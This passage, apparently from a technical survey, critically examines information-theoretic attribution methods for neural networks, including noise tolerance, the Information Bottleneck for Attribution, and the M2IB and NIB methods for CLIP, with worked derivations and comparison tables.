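A high score means the layer has discarded much of the information about the word. In the paper's supplement, the example sentence is "It is very funny!", where "It" tolerates a lot of noise and "funny" only a little. The calculation treats the words as independent and uses the same σ_i for every value in a word's embedding.

Ma and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level and fix the permitted disturbance more explicitly. Their loss is

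L(σ) = E‖f′ − f‖² / δ_f² − λ·Σ H_i

where f is the original hidden feature, f′ is its noisy version and H_i is the entropy of the noise on pixel i. They measure δ_f² by adding the same tiny noise to every pixel and dividing the mean squared change in f by the variance of the noise. They then adjust λ until the mean squared change in f is about 0.00015·δ_f². This is approximately the disturbance that noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 on every pixel would cause. The search redistributes that noise, giving less to pixels that affect the feature strongly and more to the others.

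For the feature f = 3·x1 + 0.5·x2, the best standard deviations are 0.0088 for x1 and 0.053 for x2, which give entropies of −4.8 and −2.2 bits. The gap of 2.6 bits is the base-2 logarithm of 6, the ratio of the two weights. For a weighted sum, and for most networks when the noise is small enough, the scores depend only on derivatives.

A pixel can have low entropy even if nobody could recover it from the layer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature that adds up all the pixels. Every pixel affects the sum, but nobody can reconstruct the image from it. Their formula gives each pixel the same entropy for this sum as for a layer that copies the image, because all pixels have equal influence in both cases. Conversely, a pixel in a white wall has infinite entropy if the network ignores it, even though its neighbours reveal its colour.

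The team therefore proposes a second measure, reconstruction uncertainty. They train another network, a decoder, to rebuild the image from the hidden feature, and compute an entropy from the size of the errors. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of retained information, but it also depends on how good the decoder is. Decoders with six and eight residual blocks gave similar results.

The 2022 paper *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* also treats the noise entropy as a measure of discarded information, and uses it as a first step towards counting the "knowledge points" in a network. Knowledge distillation means training one network to imitate another. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, networks trained this way had lower noise entropies than one trained ordinarily. Given the example of the sum, the lower entropies show that the hidden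 features depended on the pixels differently, but not necessarily that they preserved more of the image.

### The coherency and generality tests

Guan and colleagues tested coherency by comparing attribution maps across time steps, layers and models. To compare time steps, they trained a recurrent network to reverse four-letter sequences, which it did with 81% accuracy. The maps from their own method showed a clear reversal pattern as the network read and wrote each letter. Gradients, integrated gradients and a method that perturbs the input showed the pattern less clearly, and LRP did not show it.

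A comparison across layers used a four-layer recurrent network that classified film reviews. Measured by noise tolerance, each layer encoded less about the words than the one before. The perturbation method gave similar but noisier results, while gradients, integrated gradients and LRP showed no consistent trend. This comparison is more informative than the reversal test because, by the data processing inequality, true mutual information can only fall or stay constant from layer to layer. Gradients don't have to follow this pattern, so an irregular trend in them is not an error.

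To compare models, the researchers trained transformers with different penalties on large weights. The maps showed that the last hidden layer encoded fewer words of an example sentence as the penalty increased. With a penalty of 0.00005, the layer encoded mainly "rare" and "charm", and with 0.0001, only "rare". Gradient maps were not comparably useful for choosing the size of the penalty.

All three comparisons rely on the reader's impression of a few maps. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* criticises the study for lacking a quantitative evaluation, and that seems fair. The maps agree with what the researchers expected, but nobody independently measured how much information the layers contained.

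The evidence that noise tolerance is a more general measure than gradients is weaker. Guan and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, another transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, and argued that gradient methods require smooth or differentiable activations. But gradients are available for all four networks, and Guan and colleagues themselves computed gradient maps for recurrent networks and a transformer. Ma and colleagues rely on gradients too, since they use gradient descent to find the noise levels. The experiments show that noise tolerance can be measured on several architectures, but they don't show that gradient methods fail on them.

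Ma and colleagues tested the effect of scale on a VGG-16 network they had trained to classify birds. They divided the weights and biases of one layer by 4 and multiplied those of the next layer by 4. They report that the network still computed the same function, and that the rescaling changed the size of the gradient-based scores but not of their own scores. As described, the procedure would alter the output, because it also multiplies the next layer's bias, which should stay the same. With that correction, the test is valid for plain gradients, which become four times as large at the rescaled hidden layer.

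However, the test does not justify their criticism of Grad-CAM, which multiplies gradients by activations, so the factors of 4 and ¼ should cancel. The measure by Guan's team should also pass, because it divides by the variance of the hidden state.

A problem for noise tolerance is that it depends on the relative scale of a layer's channels, though not on the layer's overall scale. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that halving the weights of half a layer's filters discards no information but makes some pixels count for less in their measure. If the next layer doubled the corresponding weights, a ReLU network would compute exactly the same function, yet the noise entropies at the altered layer would generally change.

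### From what a layer encodes to what it contributes

A hidden state can encode a word that has no effect on the prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, adapt noise tolerance to measure information about the prediction. They add noise to a word's hidden representation and record the average change in a score that compares two classes:

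Δs_i = E[φ(h_i + ε_i) − s] / σ_s

where h_i is the word's representation, φ is the rest of the network, s is the original score and σ_s is its standard deviation. The size of the change indicates how much the word contributes, and its sign indicates which class the word supports. In their example, a headline about Google's stock market launch belongs under "business", but the model classifies it as "sci/tech" because it associates "google" with technology.

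Li and colleagues add the sign because the original measure gives the size of a word's contribution but not its direction. The new score is in standard deviations rather than bits. If φ is close to linear, positive and negative noise have opposite effects, so the average change is near zero however important the word is. The score works best where the network's response is curved, for example where the prediction is so confident that noise can hardly raise it but can easily lower it.

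### Bottlenecks in transformers

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* applies IBA to BERT, usually after the ninth of its twelve layers. A token's score is the sum of the KL divergences of all the values at its position. The researchers tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measuring the average fall in the probability of the target class. They compared the bottleneck with integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input.

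| Task | Bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, mismatched) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

The paper claims that the bottleneck outperforms both rivals on four datasets, but on AG News it does worse than both. The user also has to choose a layer and a trade-off weight. On 1,000 film reviews, the bottleneck gave better results after layers 1, 8 and 9 than after the others. If the researchers chose layer 9 for this reason, their film-review result somewhat overstates the method's performance. With a trade-off weight of 0.000001 or less, the results resembled those from using the size of the hidden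 features as scores, without a bottleneck.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, raises a more general concern. A bottleneck added after training tests the network under noise that it never encountered during training, so the result may not faithfully describe how the network normally works. His solution is to train the network with the bottlenecks in place. He uses a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them only through attention. Each of its 36 attention heads has its own bottleneck, and the training loss is

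L = L_CE + β·Σ D(q(z|Δ) ‖ N(0,1))

where Δ is the update that a head is about to add to a patch, q(z|Δ) is the distribution of a noisy code z for that update, and N(0,1) is the standard normal distribution. As in IBA, the KL divergence is an upper bound on the information transmitted, here in nats per patch.

On 100 ImageNet classes, the transformer reached 69.2% accuracy without attention and 78.2% with ordinary attention. Allowing about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and allowing about one nat per patch raised it by roughly 2 more. Only one head transmitted a noticeable amount of information at β = 10, compared with four at β = 4 and all 36 at β = 0.01.

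The single active head at β = 10 seemed to detect repeated patterns. Murphy checked this by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image, and the head's message shifted further with more copies. A post-hoc attribution map cannot provide this kind of evidence about what a message contains.

However, the nats measure how much information a patch receives from the rest of the image, not how relevant the patch is to the class. The accuracy without attention suggests that a patch can receive almost no information and still determine the classification. The method also explains a specially trained network rather than an existing one, and each value of β requires training another network for 1,000 passes through the data.

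The table summarises what each measure's numbers refer to.

| Measure | What it computes | Unit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | Change in a class's log probability when one feature is missing | Bits | Output probabilities and a way to simulate missing features |
| Shapley values of log loss | A feature's average effect on the log probability of the correct class | Bits or nats, which add up to the total change | Many runs on subsets of features |
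| Shapley values of entropy | A feature's average effect on the model's uncertainty | Bits or nats, which add up to the total change | Many runs on subsets of features |
| L2X | The set of features that best predicts the model's output | Bits for the whole set, none for a single feature | A trained selector and predictor, and a fixed set size |
| Rate-distortion explanation | The smallest set of features that keeps the score nearly constant | Number of features | A distribution for the other features and a permitted distortion |
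| Noise tolerance | The most noise an input unit can take while a hidden feature stays nearly constant | Bits or nats of noise entropy | Access to a hidden layer and a permitted disturbance |
| Bottleneck added to BERT | Information that must pass through a token's position | Bits or nats at one layer | A choice of layer and β, and a search for each text |
| Bottlenecks trained into a vision transformer | Information that attention adds to a patch | Nats per patch | A newly trained network for each β |

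## What do the bits count, and can they be compared across models?

Schulz et al. assign up to 3 bits per pixel to a monkey's face and claim that such scores are on an absolute scale, so users can compare them between regions, images and models. The scores estimate how much information about a hidden feature map's original activations, rather than about the label, remains available to the later layers after IBA adds noise.

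### Thousands of bits for a ten-bit answer

The feature map that IBA restricts in ResNet-50 has 401,408 features. At a β of 10/k, Schulz and colleagues report 0.098 units of information per feature, or about 39,000 units in total. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits.

The paper does not state the unit of the 0.098, but it is probably nats, which the IBA software uses until it makes the map. The reported starting value of 2.500 per feature is also consistent with nats. It is half of what the published formula gives, but it matches exactly if the noise has a variance of (1 − λ)σ² instead of the published (1 − λ)²σ².

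The total is then about 57,000 bits, or 5,700 times what the label can carry. If the table uses the other noise variance, the published formula would give roughly twice as many bits for the same masks. Even at β = 100/k, where accuracy has dropped to 43%, about 11,000 bits remain.

The noisy features can't provide more information about the label than the label's entropy, which is at most 9.97 bits. Nearly all of the 57,000 bits must therefore be about something else, such as the animal's pose, its fur or the lighting.

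IBA can't reduce the photograph to a "yes", because its mask only adds noise to features and doesn't re-encode them. The later layers still need a recognisable pattern across many features. The penalty on information is also low. At a β of 10/k, each nat of information adds as much to the loss as 0.000025 nats of cross-entropy, so raising the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the total loss even if it took up to 23,600 extra nats.

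*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* similarly, and correctly, objects that IBA's scores do not directly reflect the association between a feature and I(Y;Z), the information about the label. The search kept more activity in a region with 200 bits than in a region with 100 bits, but the first region doesn't contribute twice as much to the prediction.

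### Mutual information in a network without noise

Ordinary trained networks are deterministic when they make predictions, so the same image always produces the same activations. If inputs and activations are real numbers, the input determines infinitely many digits of each activation, so the mutual information between them is generally infinite.

Treating the data as a finite set of images gives a value that is finite but not useful. If N equally likely images all produce different activations, the activations identify the image and the mutual information is log₂ N, which is 20.3 bits for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Any layer that gives every image different activations would get this value, whether it is trained, has random weights or encrypts the picture. In 2018, Ziv Goldfeld's group and, separately, Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger raised problems of this kind with applying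 the information bottleneck to deterministic networks.

Some researchers obtain other values by sorting activations into bins. If an activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, bins of width 0.1 give 3.3 bits, and bins of width 0.01 give 6.6 bits. If the network then multiplies the activation by 0.01, bins of width 0.1 give 0 bits, even though a later layer could undo the multiplication.

This affected a dispute about whether networks compress their input as they learn. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw networks first gain information about the label and then compress the input. Saxe's group tried several binning methods and activation functions and found no compression phase with ReLUs, while Gabrié's group found that compression can occur with ReLUs if the task includes irrelevant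 information. A meta-analysis by Geiger concluded that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. In a study of VGG-16 by Wickstrøm's group, the estimates at one layer violated the data processing inequality, which true mutual information always satisfies.

Adding noise makes the mutual information finite, but the amount of noise then determines the result. If a normally distributed feature has standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation s, the noisy feature carries

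½ log₂(1 + σ²/s²)

bits about the original. This is 0.5 bits if s equals σ, 3.3 bits if s is a tenth of σ, and 6.6 bits if it is a hundredth. Nothing about the network has changed between the three cases. IBA's bits therefore have no meaning apart from the noise that IBA adds, and "the information in this region" is shorthand for how much gets through that particular kind of noise.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory* proposes a bottleneck that adds noise ε to λr, where r is the feature's value, and removes the randomness from the explanation by letting the noise's standard deviation s go to zero. For one feature, the paper's bound on the information is λ²r²/(2s²), which becomes infinite in this limit. With λr = 1, the bound is 0.5 nats at s = 1 and 5,000 nats at s = 0.01. A method that takes this limit can rank features, but it can't report a finite number of bits.

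### How far the bound is from the truth

IBA's information loss is an upper bound on mutual information only when averaged over images, so the score in a single map can be lower than the true KL divergence. Suppose a feature is 1 in 49.5% of images, −1 in another 49.5% and 0 in the remaining 1%. At λ = 0.9, IBA gives a value of 0 only 2.6 bits, because 0 is the feature's mean. The true KL divergence is 6.6 bits, because this value narrows the possibilities to one image in a hundred. The two common values get 3.2 bits each, although their true divergence is 1.0. Averaged over all images, the score is 3.2 bits and the true divergence is 1.1, so the bound still holds for the average.

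Correlated features, by contrast, inflate the score because IBA counts each one as if it were independent. In the earlier example of 64 identical features, this made the bound 13 times too high. It is hard to determine how much this inflates the 57,000 bits for ResNet-50, because estimates from samples have a low maximum value.

An obvious check would be to compare how likely a noisy feature map z is given its own image r_i with how likely it is on average over N images, including r_i:

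log₂ [ p(z|r_i) / ( (1/N) Σ_j p(z|r_j) ) ]

The average in the denominator includes the term p(z|r_i)/N, so the ratio is at most N and the estimate is at most log₂ N bits. With 10,000 images, the ceiling is 13.3 bits. An estimate of 57,000 bits would require at least 2^57,000 images.

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a general version of this limit in 2018. If a method makes no assumptions about the distribution, any lower bound on mutual information it can guarantee from N samples grows no faster than the logarithm of N. The reason resembles a problem with drawing slips of paper from a hat. If you draw 1,000 slips, returning each one before the next draw, and never see the same slip twice, the hat probably contains at least a few hundred thousand slips, but you can't tell whether it contains a million or a trillion.

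This theorem means that nobody can confirm from ordinary datasets that the true value is anywhere near 57,000 bits. It doesn't invalidate IBA's bound, which comes from a formula and is an upper bound rather than a lower one. But if the bound is three times too high for one network and ten times too high for another, comparing their scores could be misleading, and nobody could detect this from the data.

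### One function, several scores

A layer's width can affect the bits even when the network computes the same function. Suppose an engineer duplicates every channel in a layer and halves the layer's outgoing weights. The next layer receives the same total as before, so the network's function is unchanged. But IBA adds independent noise to each copy, and the next layer averages some of that noise away.

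For one normally distributed feature at λ = 0.5, the signal and the noise are equally strong and IBA's average score is 0.44 nats. With two copies of the feature, λ = 0.41 gives the next layer the same signal-to-noise ratio, but the scores add up to 0.58 nats. With 64 copies, the total is 1.22 nats. The true information is 0.35 nats in all three cases. IBA's scores therefore violate implementation invariance, which plain gradients at the input satisfy.

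The software can add to this effect. According to the IBA documentation for TensorFlow, it divides β by the number of features by default, so each nat carries a smaller penalty in a layer with more features, and the optimization is under less pressure to remove it. In ResNet-50, moving the bottleneck from the third group of layers to the fourth halves the feature map to 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 features, which doubles the penalty per nat.

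Matching the sizes of the layers would remove the difference in bits due to size but not the difference due to redundancy. Spiridonov and colleagues passed patches of a layer's input through the layer in nine convolutional networks and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the layer's output. They measured R², the proportion of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered. For four ResNet-50 layers with the same number of inputs and outputs, R² was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

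In every network, R² tended to be lower where the patches actually vary in more directions relative to the number of output channels. This ratio predicted R² better than the layer's nominal dimensions did, although in VGG-16 the layer's depth predicted it even better. R² does not measure bits, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat it as a lower bound because stronger decoders can recover more. Still, the result suggests that layers of the same shape differ widely in how redundant their features are, and the error in IBA's bound depends on that redundancy.

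The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Zhang and colleagues found that the overestimate grows towards the input of VGG-16. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* presents its scores for BERT as insight into how information flows through the layers. BERT's layers all have the same width, so differences in width can't explain a trend in the scores, but the trend could still partly reflect a change in redundancy.

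A feature's score also depends on the reference images used to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If a feature has a value of 5 and the reference images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its score at λ = 0.5 is 1.18 bits. If the reference set contains only dogs, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the same feature scores 0.64 bits. The worked example on the IBA project page uses reference images from ImageNet. Someone studying chest X-rays would use other X-rays, so 3 bits in an X-ray and 3 bits in a photograph would be measured against different populations.

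Two less visible settings can also change the result. The software sets a minimum standard deviation for each feature, 0.01 by default, which changes the scores of features that vary less than this. It also treats features as inactive if they are non-zero in 1% or fewer of the reference images. It sets these features to zero and assigns them no information. A feature that responded to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would fall below this threshold. Such features are unlikely halfway through a network, but more plausible in its last layers.

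### What a score of zero guarantees

IBA's formula gives zero only if λ is zero, which means noise has completely replaced the feature and later layers receive nothing from it. If the network still predicts the target class, the feature evidently isn't necessary for that prediction. This argument holds for a single image, however loose the bound is. It is the strongest argument for bits, because a saturated feature can have a gradient near zero even when it is necessary for the prediction.

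The guarantee applies to the network with the bottleneck in place. Schulz and colleagues state that the original network might still use information from a region with a score of zero. A doctor who sees a score of zero on part of a scan can conclude that the network didn't need the features there to produce its output, but it may still have used them.

The bits count information in hidden features rather than pixels. In VGG-16, each position at conv4_1 depends on a patch of 60 × 60 pixels but covers only 8 × 8 pixels of the finished map. If a position scores zero, its neighbours may still pass on information about the pixels beneath it. To make a claim about the pixels, a user has to alter them and run the network again.

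In practice, scores also never reach exactly zero, because the sigmoid function never makes λ exactly zero. If λ is 0.0067 for every feature in a block of 10 × 10 positions, the block's score is about 5 bits in total, or 0.0008 bits per pixel, which would look like zero on any colour scale. But 5 bits would be enough to distinguish 32 classes, so the bound alone doesn't show that the block is irrelevant. A user can find out by setting λ to exactly zero there and checking the prediction. The software can run the network with the noise switched on, which makes it easy to compare restricted and unrestricted outputs.

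### Redundant evidence and the missing sign

A region can score zero for different reasons. Suppose a picture contains two similar dogs, a cat and a patch of sky, and the target class is "dog". The sky, the second dog and the cat may all be blank on the map. The sky has no effect on the prediction. The second dog supports it but adds little to the first, so the search may leave it out to use fewer bits. The cat lowers the probability of "dog", so adding noise to it raises that probability.

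IBA cannot give any part of an image a negative score, because a KL divergence is never negative. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory* lists this as a limitation and shows a related failure in M2IB, a bottleneck method for networks that match images with captions. M2IB's map for a dog also highlights a cat's face. An ideal search for "dog" should remove the cat, but if it doesn't, the map shows evidence against the class in the same colour as evidence for it. A method with signed scores, such as Gradient × Input, could at least give the cat a negative score.

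The user can distinguish these cases by adding noise to one region of the original network at a time. Removing the sky leaves the prediction unchanged, and removing the cat raises the probability of "dog". Removing only the second dog may also change the prediction very little, so the user has to remove both dogs to see that they are substitutes. These tests measure changes in probability or log probability, which relate to the label more directly than IBA's bits do.

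### Which comparisons the unit permits

A defender of IBA could reply that every measurement depends on conditions, and that a bound with a stated unit still allows comparisons that raw gradients do not. This reply has some merit. If an engineer triples one channel and divides the next layer's corresponding weights by three, the gradient at that channel falls to a third. IBA's score stays the same because the feature's value, mean and standard deviation all triple, provided that the software's minimum standard deviation doesn't interfere. Gradient × Input also stays the same, so this is an advantage over plain hidden-layer gradients but not over every gradient score.

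Bits are safest to compare between regions of one map, where the network, layer, noise and β are the same. If one region has 500 bits and another has 50, the search kept far more of the first, although redundancy may exaggerate the ratio.

To compare bits between two images in the same network, the user also has to check how well the network predicts each target under noise. For example, at a β of 10/k, IBA's Readout Bottleneck lets through less information than its Per-Sample Bottleneck, but it also gives much lower accuracy, so the lower bit count doesn't necessarily mean that less information is enough for the same prediction. A fairer comparison would adjust β for each image until the target reached the same probability, such as 0.9, and then compare the bits.

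Comparisons between networks also need the same reference images and software settings, and several runs per image, because random noise makes the maps vary between runs. The proportion of bits within a region is probably more comparable than the number of bits, because an error in the bound by a constant factor cancels out. Using the proportion would remove the effect of copying every channel equally, but not the effect of redundancy that varies across the image. Absolute totals for networks of different widths remain hard to interpret even with these precautions.

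Schulz and colleagues' evaluation does not test the absolute scale. Their degradation and bounding-box tests use only the ranking of regions or pixels, and Sensitivity-n removes random sets of pixels and correlates their scores with the drop in output. Multiplying every score for VGG-16 by ten would not change any of the three results. A direct test could copy the channels of a trained network, as in the example above, and measure how much the bits change while the function stays the same.

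## Do information measures avoid gradients and their instability?

Some information measures need no gradients from the network they explain. For example, prediction difference and Shapley values of log loss use only its output probabilities. But most of the claims made for measuring relevance in bits are based on IBA and noise tolerance, which do rely on gradients because both use gradient descent to set how much noise to add.

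### Gradients in IBA's search

Schulz and colleagues present IBA as an alternative to backpropagation that measures information in the forward pass. That describes the last step, where a formula converts the mask into bits. To find the mask, however, the program sends derivatives back through every layer above the bottleneck. For one feature, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the mask is

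∂L_CE/∂λ_i = (r_i − ε_i) · ∂L_CE/∂Z_i

where r_i is the feature's value and ε_i is the noise. The search starts with λ at 0.993, so Z is almost identical to the original features. Averaged over the noise, the right-hand side is then approximately (r_i − μ_i)·∂L_CE/∂r_i. This is Gradient × Input at a hidden layer, with the feature's mean as the zero point, so the search begins with an ordinary gradient score.

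The later steps use gradients at other points, which helps with saturation. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 and a mean of 0, and the upper layers compute 1 − e^(−5x). Ignoring the noise, the derivative of the output with respect to λ is 0.035 at the start, 0.41 at λ = 0.5 and 1.84 at λ = 0.2. The information penalty lowers λ until the output begins to degrade, and by then the gradient is large enough to stop the decrease.

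Schulz and colleagues also write that IBA supports any activation function, which is too strong. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold. If the upper layers contained one, the search would get no gradient from the prediction and would follow only the penalty, removing necessary features along with the rest. IBA's Readout Bottleneck needs gradients only during training, but its training would fail for the same reason.

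### Noise tolerance in the limit of small noise

The link to gradients is closer for noise tolerance. Ma and colleagues look for the largest noise on each pixel that leaves a hidden feature f almost unchanged, and they assume the network is approximately linear within this small range. Their loss and this assumption are enough to calculate the scores directly. The derivation here does not come from their paper.

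Let g_i = ∂f/∂x_i be the derivative of the hidden feature with respect to pixel i. This is a list of numbers, one for each activation in the layer. If the network is locally linear and the noise on each pixel is independent, the expected disturbance is

E‖f′ − f‖² = Σ σ_i²·‖g_i‖²

The loss then splits into a separate term for each pixel:

L(σ) = Σ [ σ_i²·‖g_i‖²/δ_f² − λ·log σ_i ] + constant

Here λ is the weight on the entropy, not IBA's mask. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_i to zero gives

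σ_i = δ_f·√(λ/2) / ‖g_i‖

and the entropy of the noise is therefore

H_i = −log‖g_i‖ + constant

The constant is the same for every pixel, so when the noise is small, noise tolerance ranks pixels exactly as gradient size does, with lower entropy corresponding to a larger gradient.

The derivation also shows that these scores are comparable between layers because ‖g_i‖ is divided by δ_f. In the same limit, δ_f is proportional to the overall size of the gradient across all pixels. When Ma and colleagues rescaled a layer, ‖g_i‖ and δ_f changed by the same factor, so the entropy stayed the same. The entropy formula contributes only the logarithm, so scaling a layer's gradient norms to make their squares add up to 1 and then taking logarithms would make the scores equally comparable.

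The logarithm can make the scores less stable. If a small change to the image reduces a pixel's gradient from 0.01 to 0.0001, a gradient map hardly changes, but the entropy rises by 6.6 bits. However, ‖g_i‖ combines the derivatives of every activation in a layer, so it may vary less than the derivative of a single logit. A gradient method that used the same norm would have the same advantage.

### What finite noise adds

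Real noise has a finite size and reaches parts of the function that the gradient does not describe. The saturated function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) shows the effect at x = 1, where the gradient is 0.034. In this example, also worked here, the tolerated change is the root-mean-square (RMS) change in the output. The gradient predicts a tolerable noise equal to this change divided by 0.034. The true value comes from the exact mean squared change under normally distributed noise:

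E[(f(x + n) − f(x))²] = e^(−10) · (e^(50σ²) − 2e^(12.5σ²) + 1)

| Tolerated RMS change in output | Noise predicted by the gradient | True tolerable noise | Difference in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.8 bits |
| 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.29 | 2.4 bits |

With a tolerated change of 0.05, the tolerable noise estimated from the gradient is five times the actual value. Noise of the estimated size often pushes x down to where the function is steep, so the output changes much more than it would if the gradient stayed at its x = 1 value. Measuring noise tolerance therefore captures some of the importance that the gradient misses because of saturation.

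The correction is only partial. At x = 0, where the gradient is 5, both calculations allow noise of 0.01 for a tolerated change of 0.05. The gradient gives an entropy difference of 7.2 bits between x = 0 and x = 1. The true difference is 4.8 bits, so the saturated input, x = 1, still looks much less important than x = 0.

Finite noise also smooths out rapid swings in the gradient. The gradient of f(x) = 0.01·sin(100x) alternates between 1 and −1, passing through 0. Where the gradient is 0, the small-noise formula gives infinite entropy. But with a tolerated change of 0.005, the true tolerable noise is 0.0059 where the gradient is 1 and 0.0088 where it is 0, a difference of only 0.6 bits.

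How much this helps in practice depends on how large a disturbance is permitted. Ma and colleagues keep it small, and pixels with large gradients receive the least noise. Their ranking of the most important pixels is therefore probably close to the gradient's, but the two differ more for unimportant pixels, which receive more noise.

The effect of larger noise is also harder to measure. In the row for 0.05, about half of the mean squared change comes from about one random draw in 500. A program that took 100 draws would miss all of these rare draws about four times in five and would then allow too much noise.

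### The grid pattern

The network's architecture causes a separate problem for IBA's search. Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps with a stride of 2, so a layer computes an output only at every second position in each direction. If its filter is one position wide, the layer reads only a quarter of the positions. Noise at the skipped positions does not affect the prediction, so the search removes all the information there. In Schulz and colleagues' example, from an early layer of ResNet-50, the resulting map has a regular grid across the picture.

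Schulz and colleagues remove the grid by blurring the mask at every step of the search, with a standard deviation of one grid position in their final settings. This blur turns an alternating row of 1, 0, 1, 0 into values between 0.49 and 0.51, so neighbouring positions can no longer have very different values. They point out that the blur also averages the gradients that guide the search, which blurring the finished map would not do. They report that it also reduces overfitting to small areas.

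The grid correctly shows which positions the next layer reads, and a gradient map at the same layer would have zeros in the same places. But the grid reflects how the layer is built, and most users want to know about the picture. The blur hides the grid and also removes fine detail. At the layers Schulz and colleagues recommend, one grid position covers 8 × 8 pixels, so IBA cannot show sharp differences at that scale even if the network relies on them.

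### M2IB and the trade-off weight

Later bottleneck methods mostly explain CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each outputs a list of numbers. CLIP measures how well a caption fits by the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. IBA's cross-entropy can't be computed here because there is no class label to compare the output with.

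Ying Wang, Tim Rudner and Andrew Wilson adapted IBA to this setting in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023). Their method, M2IB, places a bottleneck in a layer of each encoder and searches for a mask that keeps the similarity high while passing little information. So instead of a label, it uses the caption to explain the image and the image to explain the caption.

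In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhiyu Zhu and colleagues examine how sensitive M2IB is to the trade-off weight β. Their main measure is confidence drop, the fall in the model's confidence when only the highest-scoring parts of the image or caption remain, so lower is better. On ImageNet, M2IB's confidence drop for text was 1.19 at β = 0.01, 2.54 at β = 0.1 and 4.56 at β = 0.9. For images, it was 0.84, 1.20 and 2.15 at the same settings.

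M2IB is therefore quite sensitive to β, more so for text than for images. Without ground truth for the map, a user has no obvious way to choose β. Choosing the value with the lowest confidence drop would tune the explanation to the test meant to evaluate it.

### The Narrowing Information Bottleneck

Zhu and colleagues propose the Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), which has no β and no random noise. It replaces the mask with a single number λ for the whole layer and lets the noise shrink to zero, so the upper layers receive λz, where z is the original hidden feature map. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the bottleneck goes from closed to fully open. The score of position i is

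A_i = Σ_c ∫₀¹ (∂I/∂z̃_ic) · (∂z̃_ic/∂λ) dλ

where c runs over the channels, z̃ = λz, and I stands for the information about the target.

Because z̃ is λz, its derivative with respect to λ is simply z. Substituting this, and writing S for the quantity that the program actually computes, gives

A_i = Σ_c z_ic · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂z_ic (λz) dλ

This is the formula for integrated gradients, applied to hidden features instead of pixels, with a baseline of zero. NIB was developed from the information bottleneck, but its calculation is gradient-based.

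The unit also changes, from bits to similarity. Zhu and colleagues use S, the cosine similarity between the image and the caption, in place of mutual information, as M2IB does. If S is 0.30 with the full features and 0.05 with all of them set to zero, the scores add up to the difference, 0.25. Unlike IBA's scores, they can be negative.

NIB's bound is infinite without noise, so the theory does not restore the connection to information. The paper's proof for the noiseless limit lets two values of λ approach each other, so it does not establish that the ordering of information is preserved.

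Zhu and colleagues also state that the chain rule makes NIB implementation invariant, which is true for the layers above the bottleneck but not for the whole network. For example, one network might keep x1 and x2 at separate hidden positions and add them later, while another adds them first and leaves the second position empty. Both compute x1 + x2, but for inputs of 2 and 3, NIB scores the positions 2 and 3 in the first network and 5 and 0 in the second.

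Removing the noise eliminates variation between runs, which helps when two people need to reproduce the same map. But a deterministic method can still be sensitive to small changes in the image, as plain gradients are.

### NIB's results against M2IB

Zhu and colleagues report that NIB improves image explanations by 9% on average and text explanations by 59%, while taking 64% less time per example than M2IB. They compared the two methods on ImageNet and two datasets of captioned photographs, Conceptual Captions and Flickr8k. The table gives the confidence drop for NIB and for M2IB at two values of β from their sensitivity study.

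| Dataset and input | M2IB, β = 0.1 | M2IB, β = 0.01 | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, image | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Conceptual Captions, text | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, image | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, text | 2.54 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Flickr8k, image | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Flickr8k, text | 2.08 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

NIB's advantage over M2IB on images depends on M2IB's β. When β is 0.01, M2IB has a lower confidence drop than NIB on all three datasets. NIB still does slightly better on a second measure, the percentage of images for which removing the low-scoring parts raises the model's confidence. For text, NIB's confidence drop is much lower than M2IB's at either value of β.

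The lead for text reversed in a later comparison. *TIB* reports text confidence drops of 0.90 for M2IB and 1.13 for NIB on 5,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, compared with 1.71 and 0.27 in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison. The samples differ, and the details of the test may too, but a result that reverses under such changes is weak evidence for either method.

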